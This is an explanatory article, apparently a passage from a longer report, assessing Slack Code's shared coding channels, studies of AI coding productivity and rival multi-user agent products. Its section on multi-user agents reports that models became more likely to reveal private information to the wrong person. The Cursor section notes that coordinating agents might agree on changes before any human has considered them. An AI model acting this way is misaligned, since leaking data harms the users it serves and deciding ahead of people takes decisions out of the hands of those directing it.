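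Above all, Slack's figure has no comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined public pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Among developers about to switch to a newer model, about 78% of pull requests merged within one hour of opening. This can't show which way of working is faster, because Slack starts measuring earlier, when the channel opens, and about two-thirds of those pull requests were in the developer's own repository, where the developer may not have to wait for anyone. But quick merges are clearly common for agents' code even without a shared channel.

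To show that code channels save time, Slack would need to report how long similar tasks took in threads or private sessions, measured from when someone raised the problem.

### Tenfold pull requests, 40% more people

Cognition's figure is larger. Its merged pull requests rose tenfold while its staff grew by about 40%, which is roughly seven times as many per employee (10 divided by 1.4). If Cognition mostly hired salespeople in those months, the rise per engineer was larger.

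The number of pull requests is a poor measure of value. An engineer can put a feature in one large pull request or split it into ten small ones, and agents make small ones easy to produce. Ten pull requests that correct a help page count ten times as much as one that repairs the payment system. Some of the new pull requests may also correct mistakes in earlier ones.

Even a count of merges can be weak evidence that a team has improved, since it can rise simply because people accept their own agents' work. In a sample of 2,019 merged pull requests, Hua found that 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from any other account. Those were public projects, and a company such as Cognition may be stricter.

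The tenfold rise also can't measure the effect of Slack Code, because Wang gave the figure at the product's launch and it described the months before. Cognition had long used Devin in Slack threads, and Devin also works through a web app. During those months the company may have improved Devin, switched to better AI models or encouraged everyone to use it more. Cognition also makes and sells Devin, so its staff probably use it more heavily and skillfully than a typical customer would.

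At the launch, Malte Ubl of Vercel said that code channels raise the complexity of the tasks he can complete in Slack "by one order of magnitude", or about tenfold. He attributed this to a team's ability to split the discussion into several threads. This is a personal impression of an early version, and he didn't describe a way of measuring complexity.

### How much of Anthropic's code comes through Slack?

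Conor Bronsdon, the host of Chain of Thought, told DeLanghe that Anthropic says it now does most of its coding in Slack. DeLanghe made the weaker claim that Anthropic pushes "a lot of code through Slack", because the conversation happens there, not because of the quality of Slack's interface. She said that instead of writing long requirements documents or even filing bugs, people there generally mention a problem in a channel and tag Claude, which does the work.

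In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of the product team's code. This figure may be the origin of Bronsdon's stronger wording. The announcement doesn't give a share for the whole company, and the internal tool may differ from the one customers get. The figure also doesn't measure whether the team delivers more, since Claude could be writing 65% of the same amount of code.

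More importantly, Anthropic reported this two months before Slack Code launched, so its experience supports putting a coding agent where people already talk, but isn't evidence that they need a code channel. DeLanghe said some launch partners were hard to convince at first because they already shipped code with their agents in Slack and didn't see why they would need anything more. She thinks such companies underestimate how far ahead they are, and that code channels make the practice easier for everyone else to discover. If she is right, code channels mainly benefit beginners, and the experience of Anthropic or Cognition is a poor guide to how much a new customer will gain.

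### What studies of coding agents have found

Seaman told the launch audience that when he asks executives what measurable productivity gain they have had from AI, "the room generally goes quiet". He blames this on people using AI alone, cut off from their colleagues' conversations. But even researchers who study individual developers have found the gain difficult to measure.

Early studies of AI coding assistants were encouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, traces the most repeated figure to an experiment by GitHub's own researchers. In it, 95 developers built a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55% faster. A later randomized trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the trial found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers, and that senior developers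 who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Both experiments tested assistants much simpler than today's agents.

METR then found the opposite effect in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. The 16 experienced open-source developers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer). On average, they overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points.

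That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI this time, and the 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster. The intervals around both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%, so neither result establishes whether AI made developers faster or slower.

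METR considers even these estimates unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem to have some idea which tasks suit an agent, so their judgment can help a team decide what to hand over.

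In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected such a gap, because people with AI take on tasks that are quick but not very important, such as a dashboard they would never have built by hand. The same could easily happen in code channels. A team that fixes forty small complaints in a week may gain less than one that fixes two important ones.

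The survey has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains in value.

Hua's study is more recent and much larger. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the interruption and compared them with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (interval: −1.4 to +4.3).

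The results were similar for model upgrades earlier and later in the year. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

If a better coding model doesn't lead to more finished work, something other than writing code may be holding developers back, which would fit Seaman's argument. Another explanation is that the measure had almost no room to improve, since about 94% of the developers' pull requests already merged within a week. The stronger model could also have produced better code, or handled harder tasks, without changing the count. Cognition's tenfold rise doesn't capture code quality or task difficulty either.

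These studies mostly follow individuals. *Vibe Coding* describes a 2024 report on organizations by DORA, a research program that surveys software teams. Developers had come to expect individual gains from AI, yet their organizations' delivery was getting slower and less stable. The survey is old by the standards of coding agents and can't establish why delivery got worse, but it does show why Slack can't treat the sum of individual gains as a team gain.

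### When two people share one AI

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Slack's claim. In it, 20 computer science students solved programming problems in three ways: in pairs with one shared AI, in pairs where each student had a personal AI, and alone with an AI. The table gives the averages, with ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

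| Measure | Pair, shared AI | Pair, personal AIs | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding its suggestions | 6.05 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Found the AI disruptive | 2.71 | 6.18 | 6.01 |
| Share of AI suggestions used | 67% | 45% | 83% |
| Share of code written by the AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| Subtasks completed | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The shared AI did well on the measures Slack cares about. Students took more responsibility for its suggestions when a partner could see them, and one said she would try to understand the code before pasting it. They also found the shared AI much less disruptive. With personal AIs, partners had different information and ended up in separate conversations.

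But the pairs were no faster, completing about as many subtasks as a student working alone. Two students working separately would have finished about 3.4 subtasks in the time a pair with a shared AI finished 1.5. A company might accept the lower output for a difficult change to its payment system, where a second person may prevent an expensive mistake, but it would be hard to justify for a change to a button.

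To help students learn, the AI in this experiment gave hints and avoided revealing solutions. A coding agent does the work itself, so a second person in a code channel needn't spend nearly as much time. The benefit also depended on the partners talking to each other. One pair hardly spoke, and the AI wrote 56% of their code. Members of a code channel who only give orders to the agent could also lose the benefit.

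### Who steers the agent?

When several people can instruct one agent, they can give it conflicting instructions. Suppose a designer in #bug-button-darkmode asks for a darker purple, and a marketer asks the agent to restore the old one because it matches a campaign. An agent that follows the latest instruction will change the button back and forth, and someone will have to review it again each time.

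AI models are not well prepared to work with several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train models on conversations with a single user. When several people write, the software typically combines their messages into one block of user text, with a name beside each message. The model has to infer from that text who wants what and whose instructions take priority.

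Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on such situations. In one, a chief executive orders a project stopped, while an engineer asks to continue it and write about it on a personal blog. The model must choose which instructions to follow, based on the company's interests and each person's authority. Even leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed. They also became more likely to reveal private information to the wrong person in longer exchanges.

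The researchers gave each simulated user a level of authority, but Slack promises that anyone in a code channel can redirect the agent, and people often have authority over different things. The designer may decide the color while the marketer decides the date of the sale. A team can avoid much of the trouble by telling the agent at the start who decides what, although these results suggest it may not always retain those instructions.

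Bronsdon asked DeLanghe how a code channel works when several people try to steer one agent at once. She said it depends on the team's culture, including whether people hold their own ideas loosely. She admitted the start may be rough, but argued that people who pull an agent in different directions should do so in the same session, because they will eventually converge. If they work separately, their work diverges further and they have to reconcile it later, as programmers do when they leave a copy of the code unmerged for too long.

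This is a good argument for work that has to fit together, but a weaker one for separate jobs. If one engineer is fixing a button and another is speeding up a database search, they have nothing to reconcile, and a shared session only gives them more to read. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes the opposite arrangement, in which one person at a company with a large existing code base directed several agents. That person may have lacked knowledge that other people had, but the agents took instructions from only one person.

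DeLanghe's answer also implies that the benefit depends on the customer. Teams that already work well together are probably more likely to try code channels, so any early successes they report may be due more to the teams than to the product.

### Interruptions and an audience

Everyone who follows a code channel spends time on it. If a channel saves one engineer half an hour but six colleagues each spend ten minutes reading along, the team has lost half an hour. The channel may still be worthwhile if one of the six spots a serious mistake. Slack's figure for how quickly channels close doesn't account for how many people followed the work.

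Teams also have to agree on how to use their agents, whereas a programmer working alone can start a second agent without asking anyone. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) studied teams that shared AI agents in a document and found that members discussed the number of agents with each other.

Working in front of colleagues can also make people reluctant to experiment. One student in the study by Daryanto and colleagues felt pressure not to seem reliant on AI while coding with another person. That pressure also helped by making students more careful, but a new employee might avoid asking an agent a basic question in a channel that the manager can read and that stays searchable for years. People tend to learn a tool partly by trying things that fail, and some will do that only in private.

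This could undermine the claim about learning from prompts, because if people practice privately and bring only polished requests to the channel, colleagues won't see the failed attempts that explain why the final request worked. A team can reduce the problem by letting people experiment in direct messages and move to a code channel when they need others. Managers who want people to learn in the open could start by showing a few of their own failures.

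DeLanghe sees a greater danger in working alone. She fears that people who retreat to a terminal with an "army" of agents will reinforce their existing biases and follow a single line of thought. She said that working this way could make them very productive, but she thinks they might lose creativity. This is a more modest and more plausible case for open work than the launch post's claim that "work just ships faster".

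### What users have said since the launch

The public accounts come mostly from companies with a stake in the product. In a video transcribed by GoTranscript, one of Slack's presenters said the company used code channels to build Slack Code and that the channels are increasing its engineering speed, but she gave no figure. A partner in the same video said code channels had helped build GitHub's own Slack integration. Ubl said he now writes all his production software in Slack, which shows that a skilled programmer can work this way. But he is one chief technology officer, and he didn't say how much he writes.

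Less than two weeks after the launch, DeLanghe said the reception had gone about as well as she could expect. She did not give the number of customers or channels. No independent customer seems to have published a detailed account of using code channels. The gradual rollout may partly explain this, and companies also rarely publish the results of internal software trials.

### A study that could settle it

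Slack, or a large customer, could answer most of these questions by randomly assigning teams to use coding agents in private sessions, ordinary Slack threads or code channels. All the teams would have the same agents, repository access and merging rules. The study needs the group using threads to separate the benefit of a code channel from the benefit of having an agent in Slack at all.

The study should assign whole teams, rather than individual tasks, to code channels or private sessions. An engineer who learned a good prompt in a code channel on Monday would still know it during a private session on Tuesday, which would hide any benefit from learning. Everyone would keep their agents, so the study would also avoid METR's difficulty with developers who refuse to work without AI.

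Researchers would record every request, including those that teams abandon, and follow each one from the first complaint to the released fix. They would count the time of everyone involved, including people who only read the channel. METR found that developers struggle to report their time on one task when they do other work while the agent runs, so it would also help to compare each team's total work over several months. People who don't know how a team worked could judge the value of its finished changes, and the researchers could count the faults that appeared after release.

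The study would need to be large. For the 47 new developers in METR's later trial, the confidence interval extended about 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to five points on either side would take roughly six times as many tasks. Assigning whole teams would require even more, because members of a team tend to work alike. A study that size is too large for a small company, but Salesforce could run one by randomly choosing which teams get code channels first.

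A smaller company can still learn something by alternating between threads and code channels for similar bugs over a couple of months and noting how much time everyone spent. If threads do just as well, the team can keep its agent in Slack and save code channels for work several people need to shape.

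## Why does Slack host other companies' agents, and what do rivals offer?

Slack hosts other companies' agents because it doesn't expect to win by building a better one. In April 2026, Rob Seaman told The AI Economy, a technology newsletter, that Slack didn't want its own assistant, Slackbot, to compete with Claude Code or ChatGPT, because "that's not a winning battle or even a smart strategy." He thinks Slack's advantage is context, since it already has a company's past conversations, member list and settings for who can see what. An agent maker would struggle to reproduce these, whereas a team can switch coding agents fairly easily.

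Slack offers code channels for free and lets the agents' makers charge for the agents' work. TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* (2026) concludes that Salesforce expects the agents to be more valuable than the channels. But companies pay for Slack per user, so a free feature can still make Slack money if it keeps them subscribed. Slack also avoids paying for the AI models that do the coding.

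Seaman's promise not to compete has limits, since Slack leaves coding to its partners but still competes with them for other office work. In August, Slack gave Slackbot a full-screen workspace for research and writing, along with a mode that investigates open-ended questions using company data and the web. Many people use ChatGPT and Claude for the same tasks. Salesforce also sells its own agents, called Agentforce, and TNW reports that Salesforce staff were confused in June about why the company was promoting Anthropic inside Slack.

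### Salesforce's finances around the launch

Nuñez said of the Slack Code launch that Salesforce, Slack's parent company, "badly needs the story to land". Six days after the launch, Salesforce (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $11.3 billion, up 11% from a year earlier. Excluding the $456 million from Informatica, a data company it had bought, revenue grew by about 6%. Income from operations was flat at $2.3 billion.

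The AI figures look better, though Agentforce's growth is hard to interpret. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1.5 billion, up more than 240%, but Salesforce had just started counting Slackbot and other AI products in that total. Salesforce also said the value of Slack's new orders grew faster than in any quarter since it bought Slack. The quarter ended on 31 July, so code channels contributed nothing to these results.

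The next quarter included Slack Code's first ten weeks. Salesforce's revenue rose 13%, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026), but the company forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the following quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Code channels are free, so revenue doesn't directly measure their success.

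### The Agents tab and "Add to Slack"

Another change at the launch, the Agents tab, fits the same plan. It lists the agents in a workspace and a user's sessions with them. Salesforce says people can use it to name conversations, check statuses, flag a blocked thread or stop an agent. Without it, a company that uses Claude, Devin and Copilot would have to check three services. The tab covers only work in Slack, so an engineer who runs Claude Code in a terminal still has to check the terminal.

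"Add to Slack" is for agents that someone has built on another company's software. Normally, a developer has to register the agent as a Slack app, describe what it needs and set up its sign-in. Slack has automated these steps for services including Lovable, n8n, LangChain and ChatGPT. In Salesforce's example, a team builds a customer support assistant in Lovable, clicks the button and has it in Slack seconds later.

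Each agent a company adds gives it another reason to stay with Slack, whoever made the agent. Seaman predicted in April that Slack would have more agent users than human users within two years. A button that adds an agent in seconds may help that happen, but companies will also need to track who owns each agent and what it can read.

### Can a team check a contract like code?

Slack wants to extend code channels beyond software. UC Today's *Slack Code Brings AI Coding Agents Into Team Channels* lists marketing campaigns, legal contract review and IT onboarding (setting up accounts and equipment for new staff) as examples. Code suits an agent because a reviewer can see every changed line, run tests and usually reverse a bad merge. The other tasks have only some of these advantages.

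Contract review comes closest to having a diff, because lawyers already compare drafts with tracked changes. An agent could check each altered clause against the company's standard terms. But nobody can test a contract by running it. A badly worded limit on liability may cause no trouble until a dispute three years later, when the company is already bound by it.

A marketing team can check a price, a date or a link before a campaign goes out. It can also send two versions of an email to small groups and see which gets more clicks, but the click counts won't show whether customers found the winning version misleading.

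IT onboarding is easier to check because much of it is a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the laptop has arrived and whether the email account works. A new employee will report missing access on the first morning. They probably won't report that they were mistakenly given access to the payroll files, so someone still needs to compare their permissions with what the job requires.

Slack can now give reviewers comment-only access to a canvas and show approval requests from Salesforce's workflow software. A company could require such an approval before an agent sends a campaign, much as a repository rule blocks a merge. Approving a contract or slogan would depend more on one person's judgment than approving code does, because no automated test would have caught the obvious mistakes first.

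### GitHub Copilot in Microsoft Teams

GitHub (2026) released a public preview of shared Copilot sessions in Microsoft Teams on 21 August, the day after Slack's launch. This made UC Today's contrast between Slack Code and Teams out of date, since it had said Copilot's agents in Teams still worked mostly inside individual chats and meetings.

People start a session by mentioning @GitHub in a Teams channel, thread or direct message. They can also do this during a meeting, so Copilot can investigate a fault while the team is still discussing it. Everyone in the conversation can follow the investigation and add information.

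Teams has a clearer rule than Slack about who can change code. According to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams*, anyone in the conversation can provide input, but only people with write access to the repository can have Copilot make changes. Guests and outside collaborators can't start or steer a session. The marketer who wants "Buy today" on the button could suggest it, but would need an engineer to have Copilot make the change.

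When someone mentions Copilot again, it takes in all the messages since the previous mention. If an engineer asks only for a darker purple, Copilot might also pick up a marketer's suggestion about the label. The engineer can guard against this by saying which requests to follow and checking the diff for extra changes.

The extra approval for Copilot's pull requests exists in Teams too. GitHub's announcement describes it as optional for administrators, while its guide says it is on by default if the repository already requires at least one approval. A team should check the setting before relying on it.

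A Teams thread shows less than a Slack code channel. Copilot names the repository and the model it is using, gives a status or summary, and links to the pull request. People go to GitHub, a terminal or an editor to see the code. The Teams thread is similar to what Claude Code offered in Slack in December 2025, and it may be enough for a team whose reviewers are all engineers.

### Delta and Cursor Projects

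Delta, from the makers of the code editor Zed, lets developers share more of the work than either chat app. Sobo (2026) announced its private beta in *Introducing Delta* on 12 August, eight days before Slack Code. Delta copies the conversation and the project's working files to everyone in a thread as they change. Teammates can comment on any line of code, including one the agent hasn't touched. The comment stays attached to that line as the code changes, whereas in a code channel it becomes an ordinary message.

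Since October, developers have also been able to share Claude Code sessions through Delta. *Claude Code is now multiplayer* (Dethlefsen, 2026) explains that one person creates a link and a teammate joins from their own copy of Claude Code. The teammate's Claude receives the shared conversation as background, and Delta syncs unfinished files between the two computers. Each person directs their own Claude. An engineer in London could stop for the evening and let a colleague in California continue the work before it is ready for a pull request. Support workers are unlikely to join because they would have to install and use developer tools.

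Cursor has a different design, in which a team shares its tasks and documents but not every conversation. Khandelwal announced the beta in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* on 10 November 2026. A task board shows what each person and their agents are working on and which pull request belongs to each task. Each teammate talks privately with a coordinator, an agent that directs other agents. All the agents in the project can access decisions from these chats.

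The coordinators also communicate with each other. In Khandelwal's example, an engineer is adding reviews to a product page while a designer is changing its layout. Their coordinators detect the overlap and have the reviews added directly to the new layout. This would save a lot of rework if it is reliable, but Khandelwal gives no figures. Two agents could also agree on something before either person has considered it.

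Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, also works inside other companies' tools. In *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, dated 7 December, the company says teammates can steer one running agent in Slack, Teams, GitHub, or the project trackers Linear and Jira. The agent runs under a team account but uses each person's own sign-in and billing for the work they request. This is a sensible attempt to solve the permissions problem, since joining the conversation doesn't expose a colleague's personal credentials.

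The market also includes Buzz, which the payments company Block launched in July as a workspace for people and agents, and Viktor, a startup that puts an AI coworker inside Slack and Teams.

| Product | What teammates can see | Who can steer | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack Code | Conversation, plus diffs and previews if the agent supplies them | Anyone in the channel, within each agent's limits | Any Slack plan, plus an agent |
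| Copilot in Teams | Thread, status and links | Anyone can add input, but code changes need write access | Public preview |
| Delta with Claude Code | Conversation and unfinished files | Each person, through their own Claude | Beta |
| Cursor Projects | Task board, shared documents and pull requests | Each person, through their own agents | Beta |
| Grok Build in chat and project tools | Thread and live status | Teammates in the thread | Release of 7 December 2026 |

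### Is Slack Code the only product of its kind?

Salesforce claimed at the launch that "no other platform offers the same combination" of an open ecosystem and a shared coding environment for people and agents. On 20 August this was probably true, but only narrowly. Delta was a shared coding environment, but only invited users could use it. Slack's ecosystem wasn't fully open either, since only selected partners could create code channels.

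By December, Salesforce's claim was much weaker. Delta supports Claude Code, is adding another agent, Pi, and publishes instructions for connecting others. Teams users can call both Copilot and Grok Build. Slack Code still lets people who don't write code look at diffs and previews from several companies' agents in an app they already use, which is a useful difference but a narrower one than Salesforce claimed.

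Cursor made a similar claim in November, when Khandelwal called Projects "the first workspace" where software teams work side by side with all of their agents, although Slack Code and Delta had arrived in August. Customers can safely ignore these claims and ask instead whether the people they need in a review would open the product.

### Are channels the wrong way to supervise agents?

One critic of the 30 AI features that Slack announced in March 2026 thinks channels are the wrong structure for agents, because Slack designed them for people typing to each other. In the critic's view, a product designed for agents would be organized around tasks. An agent would take a task, and a person would see the result and the reasoning instead of a transcript. Permissions would depend on what the agent may do rather than on which channels someone can join. The critic doubts that Slack's customers will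 ask for such a product, because people tend to request improvements to the tool they already have.

Slack Code later addressed part of this. Each code channel is for one task, has a status, and keeps the results separate from the messages. But Claude's permissions can still depend on the channel, and work still centers on the conversation.

Slack says it hosts other companies' agents because the conversation should happen in Slack. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Jaime DeLanghe argues again that agents need that conversation as context. She also treats the design as unfinished. The interview in *Slack Wants to Be the Context Harness for Code* (Bronsdon, 2026) ends with a discussion of Slack Code as a first version.

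DeLanghe's argument is stronger for a single difficult task, where the reasons matter, but the critic is right about someone supervising dozens of agents, who can't read every conversation and needs a list of the jobs that require a decision. Slack's Agents tab is a step toward that list. Cursor's task board is closer to what the critic wants, but its private chats can hide the discussion that Slack wants colleagues to see.

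### What outside companies may do with Slack data

If agents need the conversations held in Slack, controlling access to them gives Slack a lot of power. Slack tightened that control on 29 May 2025, when its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) restricted how outside apps can store, use and share Slack data, and required companies that sell Slack apps to distribute them through the Slack Marketplace. The terms applied to new apps immediately and to existing ones from 30 June.

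The new terms ban bulk exports through Slack's APIs and ban lasting copies, archives or indexes of the data, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). An outside company therefore can't copy a customer's messages into its own permanent search system, but it can use Slack's live search, which finds relevant messages without storing customer information on outside servers.

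The law article also says the terms prohibit using the data in large language models. The ban is presumably aimed at training models on the messages. It can't cover every use, because Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* recommends giving search results to a language model as context.

Glean, which sells AI search for workplaces, told customers that the rules would stop them from adding Slack data to their search index, according to UC Today's *Salesforce Reportedly Blocks Rivals From Using Slack Data*. Slack (2025) said the changes would protect customers' trust while keeping Slack open to other products. The security argument is reasonable, because a copied archive can leak or keep showing messages to someone who has lost access to the channel. But the rules also favor Salesforce, because outside agents have to rely on Slack's search, and in September Slackbot still had a better version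 of it.

A customer has more freedom with an app it builds for itself. In October 2025, Slack (2025) clarified that the section on live search applies only to third parties. A large company could therefore build its own search tool, though it should read the rest of the terms first.

The rules may become harder to apply as agents store more information. Claude's notes about a channel can preserve much of what people decided there without copying its messages. Slack will have to decide how much an agent may store before its memory counts as an archive.

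### What each side could lose

A company that leaves Slack keeps its code, pull requests and contracts with the agents' makers, but loses the connection between that code and the discussions behind it. Links from pull requests to code channels would eventually stop working, and a company that uninstalled Claude's Slack app would also lose Claude's notes.

If teams moved to an agent maker's workspace, they would record new decisions there instead of in Slack, and Slack's archive would become less useful to every other agent. Cursor already offers such a workspace, and OpenAI has ChatGPT Space, a shared hub for work projects.

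Salesforce is also preparing for people to work outside Slack. It announced a connection to Claude called Claudeforce alongside its August results, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand*. In December it added ChatGPTforce, which Wheatley says lets salespeople update their deals by talking to ChatGPT. In April, Seaman had expected Slackbot to become the main way customers use Salesforce. The new connections could make that less likely, but Salesforce can still sell its data and software to people who never open Slack.

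The agents' makers don't rely on Slack either. GitHub, for example, released Copilot in Teams and Slack on the same day. But they have a good reason to stay on Slack, because chat apps reach people who don't use coding tools. The support worker who first hears that customers can't read the "Buy now" button probably has a chat app open but no coding tool.
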